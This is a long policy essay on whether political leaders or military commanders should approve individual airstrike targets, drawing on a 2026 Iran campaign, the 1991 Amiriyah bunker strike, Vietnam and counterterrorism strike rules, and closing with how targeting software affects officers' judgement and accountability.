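In 141 seconds, a leader can look at a photograph, hear the collateral damage estimate and ask a question. Twenty-one seconds is about enough time for someone to read out the target's name and what it is. Giving five minutes to each of 342 targets would take a president 28.5 hours, longer than a day.

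If officers refer only 3 per cent of the 342 daily targets to the president, about ten arrive each day, and the president can spend nearly 12 minutes on each. Officers would decide the other 332 themselves, and the president would have no chance to catch a mistake in any of them. A rate of 3 per cent is also far lower than NATO's in Kosovo, where 64 per cent of the fixed targets that the commanding general approved also needed approval from a higher level. At that rate, the president would face 219 targets a day and have 33 seconds for each.

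The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a leader must review targets as fast as aircraft hit them. A leader can review the targets of a planned strike much earlier. The United States spent the 30 days before the war moving forces into position. A president who spent two hours a day reviewing targets over those 30 days would have had more than three and a half minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, and one who started 90 days ahead would have had nearly 11. A building may change hands or fill with civilians after an early approval, so the unit making the usual last check before a strike would have to send back any target that had changed.

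Leaders could also consider several targets together. Planners in Kosovo submitted several targets at a single oil refinery. A minister who considered the refinery as a whole would have needed only one discussion and might have understood the purpose better. The 13,000 targets in Iran may have been at far fewer separate sites, but nobody has published the number.

President Trump's final order, as Caine read it out, covered the whole campaign: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." He gave it at 3.38 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, more than nine hours before the first strike.

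### Where the hurry comes from

More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to Caine's figures in LatestLY's *US Iran war over 13000 targets struck in Operation Epic Fury*. Planners had listed the rest beforehand, just under 9,000 targets or more than two-thirds of the total.

The 4,000 were not necessarily all urgent. In Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), the transcript of a briefing on 31 March, Hegseth defined a dynamic strike as one in which pilots receive new targets after taking off. There had been 200 such strikes the night before. A launcher about to fire fits this definition, but so does a newly discovered warehouse that would still be there days later. Whether a leader had time to decide depends on what would have happened if the strike had waited.

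Missile defence leaves the least time to decide. A ballistic missile fired across the Gulf arrives within minutes, and a battery's crew may have only seconds in which an interceptor can still reach it. The enemy sets this timetable, and if the crew waits, the missile may hit a base or a city. Defenders also make mistakes, as when Kuwaiti forces shot down allied American F-15E fighters early in the war. But nobody in a capital could have learned of the danger in time to stop the shot. Political leaders can influence such decisions only beforehand, for instance by deciding which settings a battery may use.

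The enemy also sets the pace when the targets are mobile launchers, though less completely. A crew can drive out, fire and hide again, so the attacker may have only minutes to strike. Iran fired roughly 350 missiles a day at the start of the war and later about 50, a fall that Kasapoglu's *Operation Epic Fury* attributes mainly to the hunt for launchers. If a president had taken 15 minutes to approve each strike, some of those launchers would have fired first. The president would also have little to contribute, because the main questions are whether the object is a launcher and who is near it, and the people watching the video can answer those better.

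There is sometimes more time to decide whether to strike a launcher. If a drone has followed one to a shed and can keep watching, the decision can wait until the launcher moves. A launcher parked beside a hospital, or just across a neighbour's border, might justify a call to a minister. A leader could take a few such calls a day, but with more than 100 dynamic targets arriving each day, at all hours, few of them could be referred this way.

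Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and then neither the operator nor the president can approve anything, however long the drone stays in the air. The Pentagon is preparing for such conditions. Stanley described plans for small portable data centres, some light enough for a backpack, that would analyse drone footage with no outside connection.

The attacker decides in advance what a drone will do if the enemy jams its link. Its makers can program it to return home, crash somewhere empty, attack only a target that a person selected before the link failed, or search for a target of its own. A government can rule out the last option even if it expects jamming, though a drone that always turns back will often achieve nothing. Leaders need to make this choice before launch, while they have time to consider it, because they will have no time afterwards.

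Unlike mobile targets, a fixed building such as a missile factory cannot be moved out of reach, and planners may have had a file on it for years. There are still good reasons to hit many such buildings on the first day. Air defences are most vulnerable before their crews expect an attack, and people soon leave a headquarters once bombs start to fall. Caine said that a "trigger event" carried out by Israel determined the hour of the first strikes on Iran, which led to an attack in daylight. Such an opportunity can bring an attack forward without rushing its approval if leaders have already considered the targets.

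After the first days, the attacker had much more choice over the pace of strikes, which seems to have depended more on American supplies and working hours than on anything Iran did. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the pace first eased because American commanders were saving long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It rose again between days 7 and 10, when weaker Iranian defences let aircraft drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000, and then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft maintenance and crew rest limited the pace, and a summary in Small Wars Journal adds the time that staff needed to develop new targets.

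Politicians also used the pace to put pressure on Iran. On 31 March Hegseth said that the United States would "negotiate with bombs" while talks continued, and that it would attack more intensely if Iran refused a deal. A government that can promise to speed up its strikes if negotiations fail can presumably also slow them down. Even a day's delay can do harm, because a surviving factory makes more missiles and a surviving depot supplies the launchers that fire them. But a leader can weigh that harm, and the delay seldom means losing the chance to hit the target.

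Targets that can wait often have the largest political consequences. The White House's count included 1,450 targets in Iran's defence industry. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* reports that, as the war went on, the list increasingly included sites that served both soldiers and civilians. The unfinished bridge at Karaj was a fixed target of this sort, and nothing suggests that it had to be brought down on 2 April rather than a week later. A prime minister would have had time to ask who used it, when it would open and how Iran was likely to respond.

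By November 2026 American strikes on Iran had become occasional. AP's *US military carries out new targeted strikes on Iran* (2026) reported that one strike, on an air-defence system, had taken "about 15 minutes, maybe five", according to Trump. With strikes this infrequent, a president could spend the whole two hours on one target.

Senior enemy commanders are the hardest case. Forces may have only minutes to strike a general seen getting into a car, yet killing him could widen the war or end a negotiation. If leaders wait for the sighting, they will have to decide in a rush or lose the chance. They can instead decide in advance whether they want him killed, and leave the duty officer to judge whether he is the man in the car and who is travelling with him.

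## The case for leaders approving individual targets

People who want presidents and ministers to review individual targets can argue that a single strike may change the political course of a war, and that no rule written beforehand will reliably identify that strike. This argument does not depend on politicians choosing targets better than officers do. The February 1991 strike on a concrete shelter in Baghdad's Amiriyah district is a good test of it, because officers, not politicians, chose the target and several of them later described how.

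### The bunker at Amiriyah

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq to drive its army out of Kuwait. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who planned the air campaign, told Frontline's *Oral History* that intelligence agencies had found more than twenty shelters in Baghdad before the war. Iraq had upgraded seven or eight of them and fitted three with communications equipment. Glosson expected Iraqi leaders to move into those three once bombs had wrecked their deeper bunkers. American aircraft destroyed one of the three on the first night. The shelter at Amiriyah, which the planners called the Al Firdos bunker, was one of the other two.

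Civilian leaders had a chance to ask about the shelters. On 20 December 1990 Glosson briefed Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, an official Air Force history, records that Glosson's backup slides named every target on the master list, including the shelters. Arkin (1997) adds in *Baghdad* that Cheney and the secretary of state, James Baker, went through the target list in some detail before the war. But a name on a backup slide was unlikely to prompt a question.

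Photographs that reached the planners in Saudi Arabia on 2 January showed that the shelters were close to where people lived. At the end of the month Checkmate, an Air Force planning staff in the Pentagon, proposed attacking them. Someone there added that the staff could not confirm any military use, and asked the planners to wait until they knew how Iraq was using the shelters. The planners waited, and on 8 February Checkmate passed on word that the Iraqis had begun using the Al Firdos shelter as a communications centre. Glosson and his staff debated whether to hit it, and some time after 3 p.m. on 11 February one of them wrote it into the attack plan by hand.

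Early on 13 February, two F-117 stealth aircraft each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on the bunker. Families were using it as an air-raid shelter, and the bombs killed hundreds of civilians. Arkin estimates that about as many civilians died there as in all of Iraq during the previous month of bombing. Both bombs landed slightly off their aim points. The Air Force history suggests that few of the people inside would have survived if the bombs had gone through the roof into the fuel or oxygen tanks.

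The planners had studied the target carefully. Human Rights Watch quotes an American commander saying that his side had examined every target for the right approach and weapon, and Glosson thought that this one got more scrutiny than almost any other. His evidence that senior Iraqis were visiting the bunker at night came from intercepted signals, overhead pictures and reports from the Kuwaiti resistance. By his own account, though, all this effort went into making sure that Iraq was using the building for military purposes, which answered Checkmate's question but did not establish who else might be inside. According to the Air Force history, well-connected families had most likely moved in because the bunker had its own power and hot water while the rest of Baghdad had no electricity.

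### Who tightened the review, and what changed

Glosson told Frontline that, after the bombing, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, wanted no more targets in Baghdad hit unless he knew about them in advance. But Glosson's notes from the time, quoted in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, record that instruction on the evening of 12 February, hours before the bombs fell on the bunker and too late to stop that night's raids.

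Schwarzkopf and Powell had begun to intervene earlier. On 8 February, while Powell was visiting Saudi Arabia with Cheney, he and Schwarzkopf cancelled an attack on Baghdad's bridges. The following night F-117s hit two of the bridges anyway, because the planners had forgotten to remove them from the list of secondary targets. On 10 February Schwarzkopf ruled that nobody was to bomb a bridge in the city without his approval.

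Civilians' role is harder to establish. Arkin writes that after the bunker strike Washington insisted on approving every target in the city. Glosson recalls that Schwarzkopf was reluctant to approve anything because he was under pressure "from the States". Glosson assumed at the time that Schwarzkopf was checking each target with his political superiors. Yet the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large official study that Arkin quotes, found no unequivocal record of bombing restrictions coming from Washington. The best evidence is for decisions by Schwarzkopf and Powell, who were both generals. They had political reasons for these decisions. They may also have been carrying out the wishes of Cheney or President George H. W. Bush, but this is an inference.

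The evidence of the president's involvement is better for the end of the war. On 24 February Schwarzkopf asked to bomb a triumphal arch of crossed swords and a giant statue of Saddam Hussein in central Baghdad. Powell agreed to ask Bush and telephoned the next afternoon with approval. Three hours later he withdrew it, which Schwarzkopf blamed on lawyers in Washington.

Arkin's bomb counts suggest that the tighter review slowed the bombing of Baghdad without ending it. F-117s bombed the city on eight of the ten days up to 13 February, and on two of the next eight. They struck only one leadership target anywhere in Iraq from the night after the bunker strike until the night of 22 February. Attacks on weapons plants and missile sites around the capital continued at a lower rate. About a third of the F-117 bombs dropped on Baghdad, 84 of 244, fell after the bunker strike. The review also let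 through some poor targets. The heaviest raid on any leadership building came on the last day of the war, when aircraft dropped 21 bombs on the empty headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath party.

Glosson considered the pause a mistake because it let Iraq's leaders work as though they were not at war. He did not expect it to change the war's outcome, but thought it might prolong the fighting slightly and leave the regime better able to survive. Arkin's research suggests the pause mattered less than Glosson thought. Arkin spent more than six weeks in Baghdad after the war, inspected nearly every target, and found no concrete evidence that any leadership building had been in use when the bombs hit it. Some of his informants were Iraqi officials, who had reason to say that the bombing had achieved nothing. But Glosson himself remembers agreeing with his superior that the targets they were then striking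 were worth much less than those of the first days.

### Diplomacy and allies

Yevgeny Primakov, a Soviet envoy, was in Baghdad trying to arrange a ceasefire when the bombs fell on Amiriyah. On 12 February the Iraqis had accused the coalition of bombing the city to wreck his mission. The next day Primakov toured the ruined shelter. On 15 February Saddam announced for the first time that Iraq would discuss leaving Kuwait, on conditions that Bush dismissed at once.

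*The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* suggests that worldwide sympathy over the shelter may have influenced the timing of this offer, and that the Iraqis may have taken the pause in attacks on their leadership as a reply to it. Neither guess can be confirmed, and the coalition still fought its ground war as planned. But if the second is right, the United States sent a diplomatic signal by accident. The president's advisers were following the Soviet talks closely enough to foresee this, but an officer matching bombs to bunkers normally would not be. The same reasoning applies to escalation. After the strike on the bridge at Karaj in 2026, Iran threatened bridges in neighbouring countries, and a commander trying to cut a supply route is poorly placed to decide whether that risk is worth taking.

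One argument, familiar from Kosovo, is that allied governments will tolerate a war longer if they have a say in its most controversial strikes. Lambeth judges that NATO's caution there made the campaign a step backward in efficiency from the 1991 war. The 1991 coalition stayed together without giving each member a veto, and Short remembers that countries joined on American terms or stayed out. Consulting an ally about individual targets therefore makes most sense when that ally can withhold something the campaign needs, such as an airfield, and it makes sense only for the targets that ally cares about.

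### The right to be wrong

The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that in a democracy civilians have a "right to be wrong". *No Right to Be Wrong* (Faculti, 2023) explains that elected politicians and their officials may make mistakes about the use of force because they are accountable to the public. A general may know better than a president whether a strike will succeed, but voters cannot remove the general. If a president decides to spare a power station, the general should carry out that decision, because the president is entitled to make it even if it turns out to be a mistake and the war lasts a month longer.

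Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls this the principal norm for democracies and acknowledges that it strains military professionalism. Under this norm, officers must carry out decisions that they believe will cost lives, but they can expect to be heard in return. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) discusses the scholar Jim Golby's view that officers should worry less about when to resign and more about whether they gave candid, expert advice before the decision. A leader who hears only that a target is legal and ready to strike has not received that advice.

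Feaver's principle is that the civilian prevails when a civilian and an officer disagree, but this doesn't determine how many decisions should reach the civilian. A president who tells commanders to pick their own targets is also exercising the right to be wrong, and answers for the result. That right supports per-target approval only if some strikes are political decisions in themselves, whatever their military purpose. The bunker is good evidence that some are, but most of the 42 sites that American forces attacked in Baghdad are not, since they drew little attention outside Iraq.

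### Questions that staff expect

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) makes a more practical case. Cohen, a military historian, studied the wartime leaders Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. He argued against his teacher, Samuel Huntington, and what he calls the "normal theory" of civilian control. In Cohen's summary, quoted in The National Interest's *Fighting Men*, the theory would isolate soldiers from politics and leave them as free as possible in military matters. All four leaders repeatedly broke this rule, and Cohen thinks they were right to.

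Cohen calls their method an "unequal dialogue", in which civilians and officers both speak bluntly but nobody doubts that the civilian has the last word. According to the Claremont Review of Books' review of *Supreme Command*, the four leaders learned enough about military detail to ask hard questions, but they did not dictate, and they promoted men who disagreed with them. The review quotes Churchill: "It is always right to probe." The International Churchill Society describes him questioning his staffs closely about even the smallest details. According to the Hoover Institution's account of Cohen's point, this method benefits decisions because people debate proposals openly and have to expose their assumptions.

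Political and military leaders had dialogues of this kind about strategy during the Gulf War. Powell recalls in his interview for Frontline's *Oral History* that Bush asked whether he and Schwarzkopf were sure that air power alone could not free Kuwait. Powell answered that he wished he could promise it would, but that the president could not take the chance. Powell, in turn, kept asking what the military options were supposed to achieve, and Cheney told him to stick to military options.

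Leaders' questions about a target are useful partly because staff who expect them do more work beforehand. The planners at Riyadh assumed that Al Firdos was either a command post or an ordinary shelter, and they stopped looking once they had evidence that it was a command post. A minister with no training in air warfare could have asked who slept there. If the planners had expected that question, they might have watched the entrances at dusk. This would have only somewhat improved their chances of discovering the families inside, because the sources who saw officials visiting at night seem not to have reported any.

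Cohen's argument supports leaders asking questions about targets more than it supports them approving each one. The leaders he describes wanted to be able to involve themselves in any detail, but no one could do so for every detail. A president who asked searching questions about five unpredictably chosen targets a day would get much of the same discipline, since staff would have to prepare every file as though it might be among the five. But the president would only occasionally have a chance to stop a particular bad strike.

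### What leaders do not know

Critics object that politicians lack the expertise for any of this. Short asks why targeting should belong to a president who is not trained in Short's profession and does not fully understand what Short is trying to achieve. Leaders who judge only the political consequences of a strike avoid part of this objection, but they do not always stop there. *Being Wrong* (2011), a Duck of Minerva blog post by an admirer of Cohen's book, criticises the book for including no case of civilians overriding good military advice. The post suggests Donald Rumsfeld, who as defence secretary pressed his commanders to invade Iraq in 2003 with a smaller force, and notes that Churchill was responsible for Gallipoli, the disastrous landing in Turkey in 1915. Cohen chose four successes, so his cases cannot show how often probing does harm.

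Military training does not guarantee an accurate picture either. After the bunker strike, Powell asked his staff what value there was in "making the rubble bounce" in Baghdad. There was very little rubble in the city, where Arkin counts 330 bombs and cruise missiles over 43 days, with none on 18 of those days. He thinks television had given even the most senior officials a false impression of the bombing. If so, Powell restricted the campaign partly because he had the facts wrong, though he may still have been right that more strikes on the city were not worth the risk.

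A more serious difficulty is that leaders see only what their staff show them. Suppose Glosson had referred the bunker to Cheney on 11 February. The file would presumably have described an active command post, with intercepted signals as evidence, and Cheney might well have approved the strike. To do better, he would have needed to hear from someone with doubts. Earlier, the anonymous officer at Checkmate had urged delay in January, and intelligence staff at the air headquarters in Riyadh had complained that the planners rushed to act on tips from Washington about targets such as bunkers, which would still be there in three days. But by 11 February the same intelligence staff had put Al Firdos on their own list of recommended targets, so Cheney would probably have found agreement even if he had consulted everyone that day.

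### Finding the few that matter

Leaders also lack the time to approve every target when there are 342 a day, as there were in Iran. Supporters of political approval reply that leaders need to see only the few targets that are politically important. This would have been easy in 1991. Arkin counts about 45 Baghdad targets that reached the bombing schedule in 43 days, or about one new target a day. On the busiest night, when the Al Firdos bunker was hit, F-117s struck 13 targets. A president could have reviewed them in two hours, with about nine minutes for each. There was also time to consider Al Firdos carefully, since more than four days passed between the tip and the attack.

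Someone still has to identify the few targets that need a leader's approval. Schwarzkopf's order of 12 February covered every target in Baghdad, and planners can apply a rule like that without knowing who is inside a building. Had he issued it a day or two earlier, the bunker would have gone up for review. But the order would have missed the bridge at Nasiriyah, a town in the south, where an attack on 4 February killed civilians and gave Iraq a propaganda success. In a larger campaign, such a rule might also send up too many targets. If planners in 2026 had referred every target in Tehran, the president could have faced a list as unmanageable as the original one.

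Referring targets to leaders by expected deaths works across a whole country, but it depends on intelligence that may be wrong. An estimate based on Al Firdos being a command post would have left out the families sheltering there. Planners misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, so a list of sensitive kinds of target would not have saved it either. Short says his crews hit exactly what he had told them to hit.

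Short would reverse the procedure. Leaders would approve whole sets of targets, such as power grids or military production, and name any individual targets they wanted spared, which he would put on a no-strike list. This saves time, but leaders have to spot the dangerous target in a long list, perhaps weeks before it becomes dangerous. Cheney had the shelters' names in December but no particular reason to cross one out. By February, an envoy was in the city, reporters were watching the bridges, and people had moved into the bunker.

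Officers can notice some of these changes themselves. Freedman's *Lessons from the bombing of Baghdad, 1991* describes planners who were anxious not to hand Iraq propaganda victories, and Schwarzkopf himself thought to ask about the arch and the statue. Officers can therefore recognise fairly easily, and in time, when a target is politically sensitive because of its fame, location or obvious purpose. Sensitivity that depends on the timing of diplomacy is visible mainly to people close to the negotiations, so political advisers would have to keep telling planners which places had become sensitive. When a target is sensitive because of a fact that nobody has discovered, like the families in the shelter, referral helps only if the target is sent to leaders for some other reason and somebody then asks the right question.

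## The case for leaving targets to commanders

Short wanted politicians to approve broad sets of targets and then not interfere. The theory behind that preference comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which still shapes how American officers understand their job. Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, quotes a former West Point commandant saying that soldiers have grown up on Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants.

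### Ends for civilians, means for officers

Feaver's *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996) describes the old problem Huntington was trying to solve. A country needs armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do nothing else. Huntington's solution was objective civilian control, where civilians decide when to use force and for what purpose, and officers plan and run the operations. The Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms* describes this as a bargain in which officers get freedom in military matters and in return obey any legitimate government. Huntington called the alternative, where civilians extend their own power into military affairs, subjective control, and he expected it to lead to lost battles.

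Suppose a government wants enemy troops out of a province. Whether to bomb a bridge or a fuel depot to get them out is a question about means, and officers have spent their careers learning to make such choices, while ministers have not. On this argument, the officer should choose the target and answer to the government for the result, while the government answers to voters for the war. American doctrine comes close to this, but GAO points out that political decisions override doctrine whenever the two conflict, so commanders choose targets only as long as the president lets them.

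Supporters also think that mixing the roles harms both ministers and officers. A minister who picks targets becomes responsible for technical mistakes he cannot foresee, and has less time to think about what the war is for. Officers who expect a minister to choose start proposing whatever he will approve, as planners did in Kosovo, and can blame him if the strikes fail. Many American officers told GAO that political control there, which was partly meant to limit damage to Yugoslavia, had increased it and put allied forces in more danger.

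The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a target is only a means. Cohen rejected it, and Brooks notes that Huntington's model depends on a clear line between political and military activity. Huntington also wanted officers to keep political considerations out of their analysis. An officer who followed him strictly would choose a bridge as a target without considering how a neighbouring country might react, and no civilian would be involved to consider it either.

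Brooks sees this narrowness in General Stanley McChrystal, who pressed President Obama for more troops in Afghanistan in 2009 and later described his own role as that of a "technician". Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further and links Huntington's separation of war from politics to America's failures against insurgencies, which probably overstates the influence of one book. Even so, a workable version of the theory must either let officers think about politics or have political leaders tell them beforehand which targets are politically dangerous.

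### The cost of waiting

Commanders can also argue from the need for speed, which does not depend on Huntington. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of how the United States authorised drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve an operation, and a single objection stopped it. According to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), military leaders complained that White House involvement under the Biden administration made them too slow to hit targets such as terrorists on the move.

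The American campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, seemed to show that delegation could speed up strikes. In March 2025 General Alex Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, said that President Trump had passed authority down to the operational commander, which let forces react to opportunities as they saw them. The Washington Examiner's *'No stupid rules of engagement' for US when it comes to war* (2026) quotes him crediting this with a faster tempo than under Biden. A faster tempo is an advantage only if the extra strikes are worth making. Grynkewich also said that forces could attack a much broader set of targets, so some of the increase would probably have happened even if the White House had kept control of approvals.

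### Johnson's Tuesday lunches

Vietnam is the standard example used to argue against political control of targets. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets over lunch at the White House, usually on a Tuesday. The secretaries of state and defence attended regularly, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not do so until late 1967.

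The Joint Chiefs supported Johnson's aims but wanted to attack the North's supply system as a whole. Parks (1982) sets out their proposal, which allowed two weeks to cut all supply routes south of the 20th parallel and six weeks to sever the road and rail links with China. They also wanted to bomb the ports and mine Haiphong harbour. Johnson ordered a much smaller campaign. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* quotes his directive of 13 February 1965, which called for "measured and limited air action" and at first kept the strikes south of the 19th parallel. He widened the bombing slowly, the North went on supplying the war, and many officers came to believe that politicians had wasted the air campaign.

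Historians who defend the limits reply that Johnson was trying to keep China out. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American forces approached the border, and his advisers could see how bombing might bring them in again. George Ball described one way this could happen in his January 1966 *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*. He warned that if the United States bombed the North's airfields, Hanoi would very likely ask to base its planes in China, or even for the Chinese air force to intervene. Washington would then have to either let enemy aircraft shelter across the border or attack China.

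Johnson reasoned that controlling the targets would give him time to ease off if China threatened to retaliate. "I knew I could keep the control of the war in my own hands," he recalled, in a passage quoted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder*. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in South Vietnam, thought Washington's fear of a nuclear confrontation was close to paranoia.

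China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam but, unlike in Korea, never sent an army to fight the Americans on the ground. This fits the historians' account without proving it. China also stayed out in 1972, when President Richard Nixon mined Haiphong and bombed the North much more freely, which sceptics can cite against that account. But by then Nixon had been to Beijing, and he wanted only to withdraw without an immediate communist victory. He was also bombing to stop a conventional invasion, which needed far more supplies than the earlier guerrilla war. Limits that were wise in 1966 may have been unnecessary by 1972. The limits were also not the only reason Rolling Thunder failed. The guerrillas needed little from outside, and monsoon weather hampered flying for half the year.

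The limits most likely to have mattered to China covered areas and kinds of target, such as airfields, ports and everything north of a line on the map. Johnson could have set those limits and let his officers decide whether to bomb each bridge in southern North Vietnam. According to Air Force Magazine (2015), Johnson's aide Richard Goodwin recalled that Johnson thought North Vietnam had secret treaties with Moscow and Beijing, and never knew which target might trigger them. That belief helps explain the lunches, because a president who holds it cannot give his commanders a rule and will want to see every target.

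### Four sets of rules in twelve years

Since 2013 American presidents have repeatedly changed who approves strikes on suspected terrorists outside declared war zones, in countries such as Somalia and Yemen. Under Obama's rules, set out in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the president approved an operational plan. The head of the agency carrying out the strikes, such as the defence secretary, could then approve a named person as a target, provided that the other senior officials all agreed and the president knew. If they disagreed, or if the person was American, the president decided. A strike required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

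Trump loosened this in the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies proposed "operating principles" for a whole campaign, including the expected tempo of strikes and how far down the chain of command approval could go. According to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*, commanders in the field could decide on any attack that fitted these principles. The rules still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but made exceptions easier.

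In 2022, Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* again required the president to approve each person whom forces could target. Strikes on anyone else needed his approval case by case, unless he had already allowed for them in the plan for that country. In an emergency, officials could ask him for a quick decision.

Even this strict version let others decide when to strike. The president's approval of a name lasted until the next annual review, and forces could attack that person whenever the conditions in the rules were met. A president could take a month to approve a name, but an officer could then act on a sighting within minutes. The complaint about slow approval therefore applies mainly to people who had not been listed in advance.

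In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive, described to reporters by anonymous officials, that returned much of this authority to commanders. Senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation, according to Air Force Times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025) says the directive ended the need for case-by-case approval from Washington. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change might weaken terrorist groups faster but would also raise the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

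### Did it matter who approved?

*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, is the most careful study of these rules, though it is more about the standard of proof than about who applied it. Officials told the researchers that the near-certainty standard took effect in about July 2011, almost two years before Obama announced it. The researchers looked for a sudden drop in civilian deaths at that point, which would suggest that the standard had caused it, and estimated a fall of about 12 deaths a month. Their totals were 607 civilian deaths in 263 strikes before July 2011 and 90 in 167 strikes afterwards, a fall from about 2.3 deaths per strike to 0.5.

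Some of that drop may have had other causes. The researchers confirmed their starting date partly by finding when the casualty figures changed most, which made a sharp fall at that date more likely to appear in the results. On their most cautious test, the monthly result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it misses by more when they include four years on either side. Lawyers and intelligence officers began checking strikes more closely at the same time, so the study cannot show whether a general applying the same standard would have done as well as the White House.

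The drawbacks of the stricter standard are also unclear. Lushenko wrote in *How to avoid civilian casualties during drone strikes* that there was no trade-off between security and fewer civilian deaths. But the study itself identified possible military trade-offs, including greater risk to friendly forces. It found no sudden change in the number of militants killed, which supports Lushenko's claim, though that number excludes any who escaped while officials waited to be nearly certain.

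The link between delegation and more strikes is clearer in Somalia. The Nation (2026) counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first term. *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) counts 48 under Biden and at least 207 between Trump's return to office and July 2026. More than half of the 132 strikes in 2025 hit Islamic State, mostly in support of an offensive by regional troops, so looser rules account for only part of the rise. Meanwhile al-Shabaab, the larger militant group, won back much of the territory it had lost in 2022 and 2023. The extra strikes did not prevent this, though the Somali government was in crisis by then and might have lost the territory under any American rules.

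Their effect on civilians is harder to measure because US Africa Command has stopped publishing casualty assessments for some strikes. The Guardian's *Killed walking home from school* (2026) reported that an American attack on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed at least 12 people, eight of them children. Airwars lists at least 21 reported deaths there, but its sources disagree about whether American aircraft or Somali ground forces were responsible. A president who delegates approval needs reliable reports afterwards to know whether commanders are using that authority well, and others need the same reports to judge the president.

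### "Maximum authorities"

Four days into the Iran war, Hegseth told reporters that American forces had "maximum authorities granted personally by the president and yours truly". In the Department of War transcript, he does not say which ranks could approve which targets, whether a casualty threshold applied, or which decisions still had to go to Washington. The Houthi campaign suggests that the operational commander had wide freedom, but this is a guess based on a smaller war.

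Hegseth also conflated delegation, which determines who may approve a strike, with rules of engagement, which determine what forces must see and know before they fire. A government can change one without the other. Trump's 2017 rules, for example, gave commanders more latitude but still required near certainty about civilians. In 2026 Hegseth boasted of loosening both. On 2 March he had said that there were "no stupid rules of engagement", as Savage reports in *Pete Hegseth boasts of 'maximum' engagement from US in Iran*.

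Commanders had more freedom to approve targets, but Hegseth had not given up choosing them himself. At the same briefing, he said that he and others had made sure that the people behind an Iranian plot to kill Trump were "eventually part of the target list". A strike had just killed the leader of the unit responsible. Hegseth added that Trump had never raised the matter. Under Huntington's division of labour, a defence secretary might decide that punishing the plotters was one of the war's aims, but putting particular people on the list is much closer to the officer's job.

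Emily Harding of CSIS defended the approach, telling the Washington Examiner that it was good to constrain the warfighter as little as possible. Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to Obama, blamed the looser rules for the strike on the school in Minab. The columnist Marc Thiessen replied that American forces had bombed a hospital in Afghanistan under Obama. That bombing shows that such disasters did not begin with Hegseth, but it is little evidence for or against White House approval, because Obama's 2013 rules did not cover areas of active hostilities such as Afghanistan.

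Huntington would have found the criticism from retired commanders harder to dismiss. Mark Hertling, a former Army general, told Savage that killing civilians could turn Iranians against the United States and ruin any chance of a friendlier government. Just Security likewise argues that rules of engagement serve a country's strategy as well as the law. On this view, civilians set the ends of a war partly through limits on fire, and a defence secretary who removes those limits gives up some control over policy. Hegseth's tone softened as more facts about the school emerged. By the following week he was praising American precautions to protect civilians, though he still spoke of "maximum authority".

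### A profession that shares its work with software

Huntington trusted officers because they belonged to a profession. They trained for years in what he called the "management of violence" and stayed out of politics. According to Brooks, Huntington counted only officers as members of that profession. The Palantir engineers who build Maven and the sergeants who check what it detects do not meet that definition.

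If software proposed most of the targets in a future campaign, an officer would still know better than a minister what a missile launcher looks like and what a 2,000-pound bomb does to a street. But much of the expertise that Huntington relied on is used earlier, to judge whether one depot matters more than another or whether the evidence for a third is weak. If a program does that work, officers have less reason to form their own opinion, and after enough years they may be less able to.

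Speed also starts to weaken the argument that commanders should choose targets because they know more than the president and can apply that expertise in time. At the pace Army leaders hope for, each member of a 20-person cell would have little more than a minute per decision, which leaves little time to use that expertise.

Accountability also weakens when a program recommends targets. An army can demote or court-martial an officer, but it can only withdraw a program, and the company that made the program is accountable mainly for meeting its contract. An officer who approved a bad recommendation might say that the previous thousand were good, and that might even be a reasonable excuse.

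Supporters of delegation can reply that officers have long depended on tools and reports they did not produce, such as radar and intelligence files, and that surgeons who use scanners still exercise professional judgement. This is a good reply if officers test the software, know where it fails and are free to reject what it proposes. They would then exercise much of their judgement before the war, when they decide which tasks to trust the software with.

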